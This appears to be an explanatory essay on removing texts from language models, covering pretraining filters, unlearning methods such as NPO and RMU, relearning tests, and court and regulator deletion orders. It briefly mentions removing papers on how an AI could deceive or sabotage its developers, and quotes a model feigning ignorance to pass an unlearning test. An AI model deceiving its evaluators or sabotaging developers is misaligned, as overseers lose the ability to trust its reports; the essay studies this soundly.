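Filtering seems less suited to removing attitudes, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) developed ways to build safety into a model from the start of training, including a filter for harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues tested one of that paper's filtered models, which had 1.7 billion weights. Compared with an unfiltered model, it was only slightly harder to corrupt with further training, and it was easier to corrupt with a prompt containing several examples of harmful answers.

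O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because exact knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can learn an attitude from a few examples because it requires no precise information. Another explanation is that a model has to learn what harmful behaviour looks like before it can avoid it. Both may be true. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

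If models need to know a subject to avoid it, filtering might make them harder to control. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions. The model whose medical tokens they had replaced refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think a model only needs to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text to refuse questions about a missing subject. The filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer might struggle to make them refuse questions about one branch and answer questions about the rest.

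Some proposals involve both knowledge and attitudes. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive or sabotage its developers. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, removing these papers would do more to keep a model from learning particular methods than to make it honest.

A government could use the same tools to hide information. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that keyword filters can easily remove particular facts or historical events, and that classifiers increasingly make it possible to remove viewpoints. The experiments on attitudes suggest that viewpoints would be harder to remove than events. A censor who filtered a widely used public corpus could also affect other developers' models, and those developers might not know that anything was missing.

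## Can a text be removed from a model that has already been trained?

Filtering only works before training. The only certain way to remove a text from a trained model is to train the model again without it, or at least to retrain the part that learned from it. Methods that need less computation change the model's output, but in most tests a little further training has restored the knowledge. Some newer models let a developer switch off what they learned from a particular source. This works well in small experiments, as long as the developer chose the sources before training.

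### Retraining only part of a model

A developer can't simply subtract a text's contribution, because each adjustment to the weights depends on all the earlier ones. Even if the developer had recorded the exact change that the *Marguerite* article made, subtracting it would not undo the slight differences it caused in every later change.

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), which limits how far a training example's influence can spread. The developer divides the training data into separate parts called shards and trains one model on each. The models then vote on every answer. When someone asks for an example to be deleted, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Each model receives its shard in slices, and the developer saves a copy of the weights before adding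 each slice, so retraining can start from the last copy that predates the deleted example.

SISA is exact, because the replacement model was never trained on the deleted example. But it saves less retraining as requests accumulate. If requests fall at random on 20 shards, 18 requests affect about 12 shards on average, and 60 affect about 19. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 requests to delete shopping records 4.6 times as fast as full retraining. For 18 requests to delete photographs of house numbers, it was 2.5 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases.

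On ImageNet, a collection of photographs that is much harder to classify, SISA was only 1.4 times as fast as retraining from scratch for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by about 19 points because each model was trained on too few examples. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the drop to about two points, but SISA couldn't remove any of those images from the starting model.

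These systems sorted records and images into categories. Dividing the corpus this way would probably harm a language model more, because it learns grammar and common facts from the whole corpus. If near-duplicates of a text are spread across the corpus, most shards will also contain one, and deleting the text will mean retraining most of the models.

### Three ways to push a text out

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and trains it a little more. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making the unwanted text less probable. It adjusts the weights to reduce

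L_GA = average of log P(text) over the forget set

where the forget set is the collection of texts to remove. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression steps do the same thing during the original training.

But log P has no lower limit, so training can always reduce L_GA further. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed that the steps can stay about the same size even after the model has unlearned a text. The model keeps moving away from its original state and soon writes gibberish. To slow the damage, developers usually add a second term that rewards the model for still predicting the text it should keep.

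Zhang and colleagues' own method, negative preference optimisation, compares the altered model with the original. Let r be the probability of a text under the altered model divided by its probability under the original. The method reduces

L_NPO = average of (2/β) × log(1 + r^β) over the forget set

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This quantity can't fall below zero. Each step is the same as a step of gradient ascent multiplied by

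w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so w is also 1. With β = 1, w falls to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as probable as before, and to 0.02 once a hundredth as probable. Training therefore has almost no further effect on texts the model has already unlearned. If β is close to zero, w stays near 1 and the method becomes gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues tested negative preference optimisation on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors. Researchers first train a model on the biographies and then try to remove them. Researchers using earlier methods struggled to remove 10% of the authors without ruining the model, but negative preference optimisation gave reasonable results even for 50%.

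Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, disrupts the model's activations instead, which are the intermediate numbers it calculates between reading a prompt and choosing a token. In words, it reduces

(distance between activations on unwanted text and a random target) + α × (distance between activations on other text and the original model's)

where α sets how strongly the method protects everything else. A question about the unwanted subject then produces scrambled intermediate results, which give the model little to build an answer from.

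### The Harry Potter experiment

In the best-known early attempt, *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove the Harry Potter books from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Training the model had taken the equivalent of more than 184,000 hours on a single chip, and the attempted removal took about one hour.

They rejected gradient ascent for reasons that apply to most books. If a character says, "Hello. My name is Harry," making "Harry" less probable mostly damages the model's handling of the phrase "my name is". When the answer does depend on the books, as with the names of Harry's two best friends, lowering the probability of "Ron" just makes "Hermione" the most probable answer.

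Eldan and Russinovich instead estimated what a model that had never seen the books would predict, and trained the model towards that. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions from the books with generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. They also trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that tokens specific to the books would score higher in the copy. For each possible next token, they then calculated

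generic score = s − 5 × max(0, s′ − s)

where s is the original model's score when it reads the reworded text and s′ is the copy's score when it reads the real text. The token with the highest generic score became the one to learn.

Afterwards, the model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". A measure of its familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its scores on seven general tests fell by less than three points each. Eldan and Russinovich wrote that they had effectively erased the model's ability to recall Harry Potter content. They also reported a few leaks, such as the model still listing Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. They published the weights and invited others to look for more leaks.

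More traces of Harry Potter were easy to find. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, tried ten prompts, and two of the answers named Harry Potter. One of those two correctly defined "muggle" but credited the books to Terry Pratchett. These answers show that the erasure was incomplete, but ten prompts are too few to measure how much was left. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples in which the model identified the characters when asked about them in Russian.

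Lynch, Guo and colleagues examined the model more thoroughly in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). They translated the familiarity test into Russian and Spanish and found that the unlearning largely carried over. The original model also did poorly in those languages, so this is only weak evidence that the Russian examples are not typical.

Lynch and colleagues' most damaging finding concerns the familiarity measure, which counts how often the model continues a passage with words specific to Harry Potter. The new training had discouraged exactly those continuations, but it left much of the knowledge it was supposed to remove. The altered model did slightly better than the original on short trivia questions, and for easy questions the researchers could read the correct answer from its activations as accurately as from the original's. The training also harmed some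 neighbouring knowledge, making the model less familiar with English mythology and with the production of the Harry Potter films.

A model can even pass a behavioural test by role-playing ignorance. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) describes safeguards that act on a model's inputs and outputs without changing its weights. One of its examples of successful unlearning is a Llama 2 response that includes the stage direction "blinks innocently" and denies any knowledge of a time-travel device, but addresses the user as Hermione, a character from the Harry Potter books.

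### Hidden or erased?

Further training is a better test, but it has to be designed carefully. Lynch and colleagues trained the altered model on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the series, and its familiarity with them returned almost to the original model's level. Because the sentences came from the books, some of that increase may have been new learning rather than knowledge that survived the removal.

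Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to tell whether a retrained model kept a fact through unlearning or learned it again. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided them into five groups of 157. They made a model unlearn all five groups, retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. The four groups don't reveal the facts in the fifth, so if the model answers correctly about the fifth, the unlearning must have left those facts in the weights.

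They applied this test to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights after unlearning by each of three methods: gradient ascent with a term to protect other knowledge, RMU, and training on wrong answers. For facts from the model's original training, the retraining restored accuracy to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. The removed facts came back even when they made RMU so strong that accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%.

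Deeb and Roger tested the objection that retraining might simply make a model better at multiple-choice questions. They invented people with random years of birth and divided them into five groups. A model that had never been taught any of these birth years was trained on four of the groups and scored at most 31% on the fifth, where guessing would give about 25%.

The invented birthdays also produced the one exception to the main result. After the researchers taught a model all the birthdays and then made it unlearn them, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy for two of the three methods. For the third, RMU, retraining still recovered most of it. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added through brief extra training change a model only superficially, which makes them easier to remove. If so, TOFU overstates how well the methods tested on it work, because researchers add its invented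 authors in the same way. Negative preference optimisation may be much worse at removing a real author who appeared in the model's original training data.

Their test can reveal hidden facts, but it can't prove that a fact has been removed. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. They tried to create such a case by training a model to hide certain birthdays while still giving similar ones. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the test worked on that version of the problem.

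Retraining a model even on unrelated data can almost completely restore its earlier performance, as Doshi and Stickland (2024) showed in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* and O'Brien and colleagues later showed with ordinary Wikipedia text. Without any retraining, putting five example questions in the prompt or rewording the question could raise accuracy on the removed subject more than tenfold.

Removed knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. People who run models often quantize them, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Ghosal and colleagues, found that quantization can bring back information a model had apparently unlearned.

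Rounding may explain why quantization can restore a text that unlearning had removed. Suppose quantization rounds every weight to the nearest tenth, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so the change disappears. Larger changes would survive the rounding but would be more likely to damage the rest of the model. A developer who tests only the full-precision version could therefore publish a model that regains the text when someone compresses it to run on a laptop.

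### Models built for removal

Because removing a text from an ordinary model is difficult, some researchers have designed models that keep sources apart from the start. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, applied an idea similar to SISA to a language model with 37 billion weights. They trained a public model on a trillion tokens of web text and froze its weights. They then trained a separate module, called an expert, on each of seven other collections, such as news, computer code and Reddit posts. Each expert learned to work with the frozen public model without access to the other collections. In the finished model, a component called a router chooses which experts process each token.

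Deleting the news expert removes everything the model learned from the news collection, because no other part trained on it. When Shi and colleagues did this, the model became worse at writing news and hardly changed at unrelated tasks. The separation lowered quality somewhat in a smaller version with four collections, which averaged 47.8 on a set of tests. A model trained on all the data together averaged 51.5, though it also used about twice as much computation. The guarantee does not cover copies of the collection's articles in the public web text.

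*Beyond Data Filtering* describes a method for keeping what a model learns about one subject in removable weights within a single network. The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer, including 64 of 4,096 neurons, for what it learned from biology articles. During training, they switched the reserved part off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.

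After removing the reserved weights, they trained this model on biology again, along with three other models, and measured how much biology text each needed to match a model that had never had anything removed.

| How biology was removed | Training steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
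| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Reserved weights | 350 | 92 million |

Deleting the reserved weights made the model as resistant to relearning as the broader filter did, while keeping the medical and chemistry articles in the training data. The researchers tested how well such weights absorb unlabelled text by training a model on English and Spanish stories and leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. The method slowed training by about 6%. However, the models were tiny, and the researchers measured how well they predicted text, not whether they could answer questions.

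Both designs need a separate part for everything that might later be removed, which is practical for seven collections or one subject but not for millions of documents. Ghosal and colleagues solved this in June 2026 by letting documents share neurons in different combinations. Their "natively unlearnable" model has 500 neurons in each layer that are active for every document, and a pool of 8,000 others. For each Wikipedia article, a random-number generator that starts from its title picks 100 neurons from the pool. There are more than enough combinations for the roughly 6 million articles, and two articles share only one or two of these neurons on average.

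Ordinary training sorts facts between the shared neurons and each article's own neurons, without anyone specifying which facts belong where. Suppose only one article contains a certain fact. When the model trains on that article, both the shared neurons and the article's own neurons start to learn the fact. Training on other articles also changes the shared neurons, which tends to overwrite the fact there. The article's own neurons are each active for only about one in 80 of the other articles, so they keep the fact more easily. Once they predict it correctly, no error remains from which the shared neurons could learn it. A fact that appears in many articles comes up often enough to stay in the shared neurons.

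To remove an article, the developer stops using its combination of neurons. In the tests, the researchers instead ran the model with the combination for the most similar remaining article. Using a version with a billion weights, they compared the results with those of a model retrained without the removed articles. In both cases, unique facts disappeared, while inferred and shared facts survived.

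Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation did far worse on an ordinary model, reducing its knowledge of similar articles about as fast as its knowledge of the target article. The separation caused no visible loss of general ability, since the new model averaged 56.0% on four standard tests and an ordinary one 55.5%.

Ghosal and colleagues then trained another model with a billion weights on web text and the seven Harry Potter novels, treating the novels as one source and sorting the web text into 5,000 clusters by topic. With the novels' neurons switched off, the model did roughly as well as one that had never trained on the novels, both at predicting their text and at answering 200 fill-in-the-blank questions about them. When they gave it the opening words of the first novel, about the Dursleys of Privet Drive, it continued with a report on a city council. Prompts optimised by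 computer to extract passages from the books worked no better on this model than on the comparison model.

The relearning test showed the largest difference from ordinary unlearning. The researchers trained each model on some passages from the books and measured how well it predicted others. With the novels' neurons switched off, their model learned about as fast as one that had never seen the books. Fewer than ten training steps reversed the unlearning in an ordinary model treated with negative preference optimisation.

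These are the most convincing results so far for removing a text without retraining, but a model with a billion weights is small, and the method requires a developer to define the sources before training. A developer who treats each newspaper article as a source can remove the report on the *Marguerite*, but if the engineer wants everything about himself removed from hundreds of articles that also discuss other people, no combination of neurons matches the request. Ghosal and colleagues call such requests an open problem. They also haven't shown that the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

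Deletion is also limited because articles share neurons. Switching off an article's combination of neurons leaves them in the weights, so anyone who had the complete model and knew the article's title could switch them back on. The developer can prevent this by permanently setting the neurons to zero, but each neuron in the Wikipedia model is shared by about 75,000 articles. Permanently deleting just 55 randomly chosen articles would eliminate about half of the pool of neurons. Permanent deletion therefore works better for a few large sources, such as the Harry Potter novels, than for frequent requests about single articles. A company that keeps its weights private could use the reversible method for those requests.

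### Removing the supporting facts

Even a perfect removal of this kind leaves facts that the model can infer from others. Wang, Niu and colleagues try to remove these too in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (September 2026). Their example is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. A model that has unlearned this may still retain the facts that Arthur is the father of both and Molly is the mother of both, either of which is enough to infer that they are siblings.

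Their method first searches for such routes. It queries the model about Ron, then about the people in its answer, and so on until it reaches Ginny. It also searches for names that appear in the model's activations but not in its answers, since these can lead to routes the answers alone would miss. This increased the share of target facts with at least one valid route from 76% to 93% in one model and from 91% to 96% in another.

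Next, the method chooses which supporting facts to remove. It tries to find the set that breaks every route with the lowest total confidence, adding up the model's confidence in each fact removed. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.8 that he is Ginny's, 0.95 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.7 that she is Ginny's. The best choice is to remove both facts about Ginny's parents, for a total of 1.5, and keep both facts about Ron's. An ordinary unlearning method then removes the chosen facts along with the original target.

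Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books in each of two models, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights and Gemma 4 with 31 billion. The table shows the results for gradient ascent. The first score runs from 0, if the model fully retains the supporting facts, to 1, if every route is broken. The second is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same.

| Model and facts removed | Routes broken | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
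|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 0 | 100% | 90.0% |
| Qwen, targets only | 0.80 | 88.5% | 89.4% |
| Qwen, targets and all supporting facts found | 0.96 | 70.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen, targets and cheapest set | 0.93 | 74.5% | 88.6% |
| Gemma, none | 0 | 100% | 81.4% |
| Gemma, targets only | 0.55 | 88.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemma, targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma, targets and cheapest set | 0.69 | 90.5% | 69.8% |

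Removing every supporting fact destroyed Gemma. Removing only a minimal set avoided this but left many routes to the targets open. For Qwen, removing the minimal set broke nearly as many routes as removing every supporting fact, but did nearly as much damage to nearby knowledge. The method became less effective as the number of targets grew. Qwen's score, averaged over five unlearning methods, fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

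The first column measures only indirectly whether the model can deduce the target from the supporting facts, because it records whether the model still retains those facts. The method does the removal through gradient ascent or similar training, so further training might undo it just as easily.

### What counts as success?

Suppose a developer removes the sentence that says Ron and Ginny are siblings, and the model still works out the relationship from who their parents are. Ghosal and colleagues would count the removal as a success, because a model retrained without the sentence would do the same, but Wang and colleagues would count it as a failure.

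Wang and colleagues' standard may better suit the person who asked for the deletion. But meeting it means removing facts that nobody complained about and that other users may need, such as the timetable that reveals when the *Marguerite* returned to service.

If the model must never produce the removed content, then any completions it would still produce after retraining without that content also count as failures. Shi and colleagues had each of their models generate ten continuations from the opening of each of 10,000 documents in the mathematics collection. The expert trained on the collection reproduced 1.6% of the documents almost exactly, and the combined model 0.7%. The public model, which had never seen the collection, still reproduced 0.1%, apparently because those openings left little choice about what came next. Removing the mathematics expert is unlikely to bring the rate below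 that.

Deeb and Roger offer a stricter version of the retraining standard for facts that nobody could guess. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had truly unlearned the date should have ended up with the same weights, apart from the randomness of training. In their notation, the condition is

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much one reveals about the other. This definition catches a model that knows the date but won't say it. It doesn't apply to facts that a model could infer, such as the relationship between Ron and Ginny.

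No one can confirm an exact removal by inspecting the finished weights because, as Bourtoule and colleagues point out, training on different data can produce the same weights. The strongest evidence is therefore a record of how the developer made the model, showing that the current weights never depended on the deleted text. Developers who use approximate methods can't provide such a record, so they have to rely on tests such as relearning, ideally comparing the results with those from a retrained model.

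Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach. That may be enough if the developer keeps the model's weights private, but hardly if anyone can download and retrain the model.

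## What do courts and regulators order to be deleted today?

Short of retraining, the surest way to remove a text from a model is to delete the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to do this, mostly with small, specialised systems. In the best-known copyright cases of 2025 and 2026, companies have had to destroy source files or stop reproducing certain works, but they have kept their language models.

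### Models built on improperly obtained data

Ever was an app for storing photos. In 2017 its maker, Everalbum, added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them. According to the FTC, Everalbum turned on face recognition automatically for most users, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts after promising to delete them. The company also trained face recognition models on users' photos and public datasets, and sold the technology to other businesses.

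In a settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum agreed to delete the photos and videos of users who had closed their accounts, as well as the models it had developed from users' photos. The settlement's definition, quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2021), covers any model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. Everalbum therefore had to delete even models trained mostly on public photos if they also used this information. It could still train new models on data it had permission to use.

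Everalbum paid no fine, so deletion was its main penalty. But by then the company had closed Ever, changed its name to Paravision and released a new model that it said used none of the app's photos, so losing the old models may have done it little harm. Ever's users also sued Paravision, and the case was settled in February 2021, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*.

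In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to delete algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. That order came before the Everalbum settlement, which the Washington Legal Foundation thought was the first of its kind. Later orders vary in how they treat models.

| Company | Year | Data to delete | Models trained on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WW International (Kurbo, a diet app) | 2022 | Children's data collected without parents' consent | Delete |
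| Ring (home cameras) | 2023 | Customers' videos that staff had reviewed unlawfully | Delete |
| Amazon (Alexa) | 2023 | Inactive child accounts, some voice recordings and locations | Keep, but no further training on the deleted data |
| Rite Aid (pharmacies) | 2023 | Photos from face recognition in shops | Delete, and tell other companies that received them to do the same |

Most of these cases ended in settlements, so courts have had little chance to decide when the FTC may order a company to delete a model.

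### Pirated books at Anthropic

Anthropic downloaded millions of books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. It also bought printed books and scanned them. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use, meaning that American copyright law did not require permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 listed books.

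Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the two collections and any copies made from them. It may keep its scanned copies and anything made from those. The rule depends on a file's source, not its contents, so if Anthropic had both a pirated file and a scan of the same novel, it must destroy the pirated file but may keep the scan.

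The agreement gives Anthropic 30 days from the final judgment to destroy the files. It must then certify the destruction in writing to the authors' lawyers, so the public may never see the certificate. Anthropic may keep files that a court or another law requires it to preserve. Such duties can conflict with deletion. In 2025, for example, a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence.

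Nothing in the agreement requires Anthropic to delete a trained model. In the agreement, Anthropic states that no language model it had released commercially was trained on any part of either collection, but this does not cover research models it never released. If the law can treat a model's weights as containing a copy of a book, a research model trained on the pirated files might count as one of the copies Anthropic must destroy, but the agreement does not address this.

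The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) rejected objections from authors who wanted Anthropic to delete its models or stop training on scanned books, because these remedies went beyond the settlement. Authors can still sue over the models' output and over Anthropic's conduct after late August 2025.

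The Authors Guild emphasises that the judge counted the destruction of the files as a benefit to authors. Destroying them keeps Anthropic from training later models on those files, but it can't affect copies that other people hold. Andrews's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion* treats the case as a warning to companies that don't record where their data came from. A company without such records would struggle to find every copy that came from a pirated file, let alone certify that it had destroyed them all.

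### Does a model contain a copy?

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich disagreed, a week apart, about whether a model's weights can be an infringing copy.

The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. The photo agency Getty Images had dropped its claim about the training, which took place outside Britain. It argued instead that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that Getty had to show that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy". Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that the model was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store any of Getty's works. Stability therefore did not have to delete anything on this ground.

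In Munich, GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine writers. Simple prompts made GPT-4 and GPT-4o produce the lyrics almost word for word. According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, the songs were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence, so the court concluded that the models contained them. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the judges found two separate acts of reproduction, one in the model and one in the output. An exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, allowed OpenAI to copy the lyrics when it prepared its training data but did not cover the copies in the weights.

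The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. OpenAI must also disclose information about its use of the songs and pay damages, which the court will set later. German copyright law lets claimants ask for the destruction of infringing copies, but the law firm CMS lists only an injunction, information and damages among GEMA's requests.

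It is unclear how OpenAI could comply with the Munich ruling. The judges acknowledged that developers can't easily remove training data from a model, but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests output filters, licences, or retraining for future versions. A filter would leave the lyrics in the weights, so it seems insufficient to satisfy the ban on storage. OpenAI might satisfy that ban without changing the model by running it on servers outside Germany.

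The two rulings disagree more about the law than about the facts. Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes Smith's finding of no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of Getty's works, whereas the Munich judges had seen OpenAI's model output the lyrics. Since models memorise some works almost completely and others hardly at all, both courts could be right about the works before them. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes the underlying choice as whether to judge a model by what it can regenerate or by how it stores information. The first approach fits the experiments on memorised books better, because it allows a different answer for each book.

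Both cases went to appeal. In the High Court of England and Wales' *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith herself gave Getty permission to appeal on the ground that reasonable lawyers could disagree about the meaning of "infringing copy". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, but its ruling will leave other questions open, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the end of July, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026).

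On 31 July 2026 the Munich court ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The ruling, which is not final either, concerned six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". Conventus Law reports that the court prohibited Suno from copying the songs for training in the United States, holding them in its model in Germany, offering that model to the public, and reproducing them in its output. The judges applied American law to the training and rejected fair use, a defence that Alsup had accepted for Anthropic's training a year earlier.

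In a related case now before the European Union's highest court, the Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google because the Gemini chatbot had used its news articles to answer questions. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the court to leave aside the questions about training, since nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on those articles. His provisional view was that training on protected works involves reproducing them. The court doesn't have to follow his advice.

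Most of the opinion concerns articles that a chatbot looks up while composing an answer. In Szpunar's view, using an article this way can infringe the publisher's rights if the answer lets people read the protected text without visiting the article, or if the chatbot gets past a paywall. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the facts remain free to use. Copyright would therefore be of little use to the *Marguerite*'s engineer. Even if the newspaper won an order against every chatbot that reproduced its article, those chatbots could still report in different words that he had warned the owners.

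### The right to erasure

European data protection law covers facts about people. Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people can require an organisation to erase their personal data in some circumstances, such as when it obtained the data unlawfully or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. Exceptions include freedom of expression, scientific research and legal claims, so a newspaper can often keep an article that its subject wants removed.

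In a 2014 case decided under an earlier law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Spanish man could require Google to remove links to old newspaper notices about his debts from the results of searches for his name. The newspaper kept the notices on its website, and people could still find them by searching for other words.

Article 17 applies to a language model only if the model's weights contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that they do not, because a model stores fragments of language and the relationships between them. On that view, people can ask for changes to a chatbot's output but cannot demand erasure from the model.

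The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, was more cautious in a December 2024 opinion, saying that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone using reasonably likely means could extract personal data about people in its training data, or obtain such data by asking the model questions. A developer can't meet this test just by pointing out that the model stores numbers.

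If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine the company, restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model. Any such order must be proportionate.

The Board also said that if a company makes an unlawfully trained model truly anonymous, data protection law no longer applies to later use of the model. The company could still face a fine for the training, but it might keep most of what the model had learned. The FTC took a different approach with Everalbum, which had to delete its models regardless of whether anyone could recover a face from them.

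Blocking answers can be the only immediate option a company offers. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT had given a false date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date but could block answers about the person, which would also hide everything else about them.

### The withdrawal of Books3

Books3, a collection of about 197,000 pirated books in plain text, was taken down without a court order. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, released it in 2020 so that people outside large companies could train models on books. The research group EleutherAI then included it in The Pile.

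In 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish group that represents publishers and other rights holders, demanded the removal of the Books3 collection. The Eye, a website that hosted it, took it down that summer. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, later disabled access to Books3 through its own page. But other people already had copies and continued to share them. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues could still use Books3 for their 2025 study of memorised books.

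The withdrawal of Books3 didn't affect models that companies had already trained on it. Meta had used it for its first Llama model, and the financial news company Bloomberg had used it for BloombergGPT. Bloomberg told the Rights Alliance that it would not use the collection for future commercial versions.

Anthropic had also downloaded Books3. Alsup refused to let the writers whose books were in it sue as a group, partly because the collection's records were too poor to identify the titles and their owners reliably. The settlement's destruction clause covers only the two other collections. Poor record-keeping by the people who assembled Books3 therefore made it harder for these writers to get an order to destroy it.

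### Is deletion worth ordering if the knowledge persists?

A deletion order can serve a purpose even if it removes no knowledge from the world. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*, Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum settlement a "course correction" because the company could not keep the "fruits" of its conduct. An earlier settlement over children's data had let Google and YouTube keep the technology they developed with that data.

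Losing a model can deter a company far more than a fine. If p is the chance that a regulator catches the company,

expected penalty = p × (fine + cost of losing the model)

Suppose a company faces a $5 million fine, would have to spend $100 million to replace its model, and has a one in five chance of getting caught. The expected penalty is $1 million if it can keep the model and $21 million if it has to delete it. The threat of deletion raises the expected penalty even if other models retain the same knowledge, but only if the company still needs its model, and Everalbum may already have replaced its own.

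The penalty can also be far too large for the offence. A face recognition model may depend heavily on the photos of an app's users, but a language model trained on billions of documents depends very little on the article about the *Marguerite*. If the language model were deleted because of that article, its owner and users would lose far more than the company had gained by using it. A rule that covers any model trained "in part" on unlawful data ignores this difference. The European Data Protection Board's requirement of proportionality takes it into account, but leaves regulators to decide how much unlawful data is enough to justify deletion.

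Respect for the author or the person is another reason to order deletion. Someone may reasonably object to a company keeping a pirated copy of their book or a photo of their face, even if copies exist elsewhere. Destroying the company's files resolves the objection to keeping them. Approximate unlearning doesn't resolve the same objection to the model, because a little further training can often bring the material back. A company that has used only this method misleads the person if it says it has deleted their data from the model.

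Bogen and colleagues argue that lawmakers often wrongly expect one procedure both to remove information from a model and to keep it out of the output. In copyright cases, courts ask whether an output is substantially similar to a protected work, and a developer can't turn that judgement into a list of documents to remove. Changing a model also can't control how people use an innocent-looking answer.

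Bogen and colleagues still consider unlearning useful as one tool among several, and think that courts and regulators should expect reasonable efforts instead of perfect removal. That standard is sensible for output, since no filter catches everything, but it would be too lenient for source files, which a company with good records can find and destroy. The *Bartz* agreement is clear about which files Anthropic must destroy, but it doesn't require independent inspection. Compliance with the Munich court's ban on OpenAI storing the lyrics in Germany is harder to check, because extraction tests can miss memorised text.
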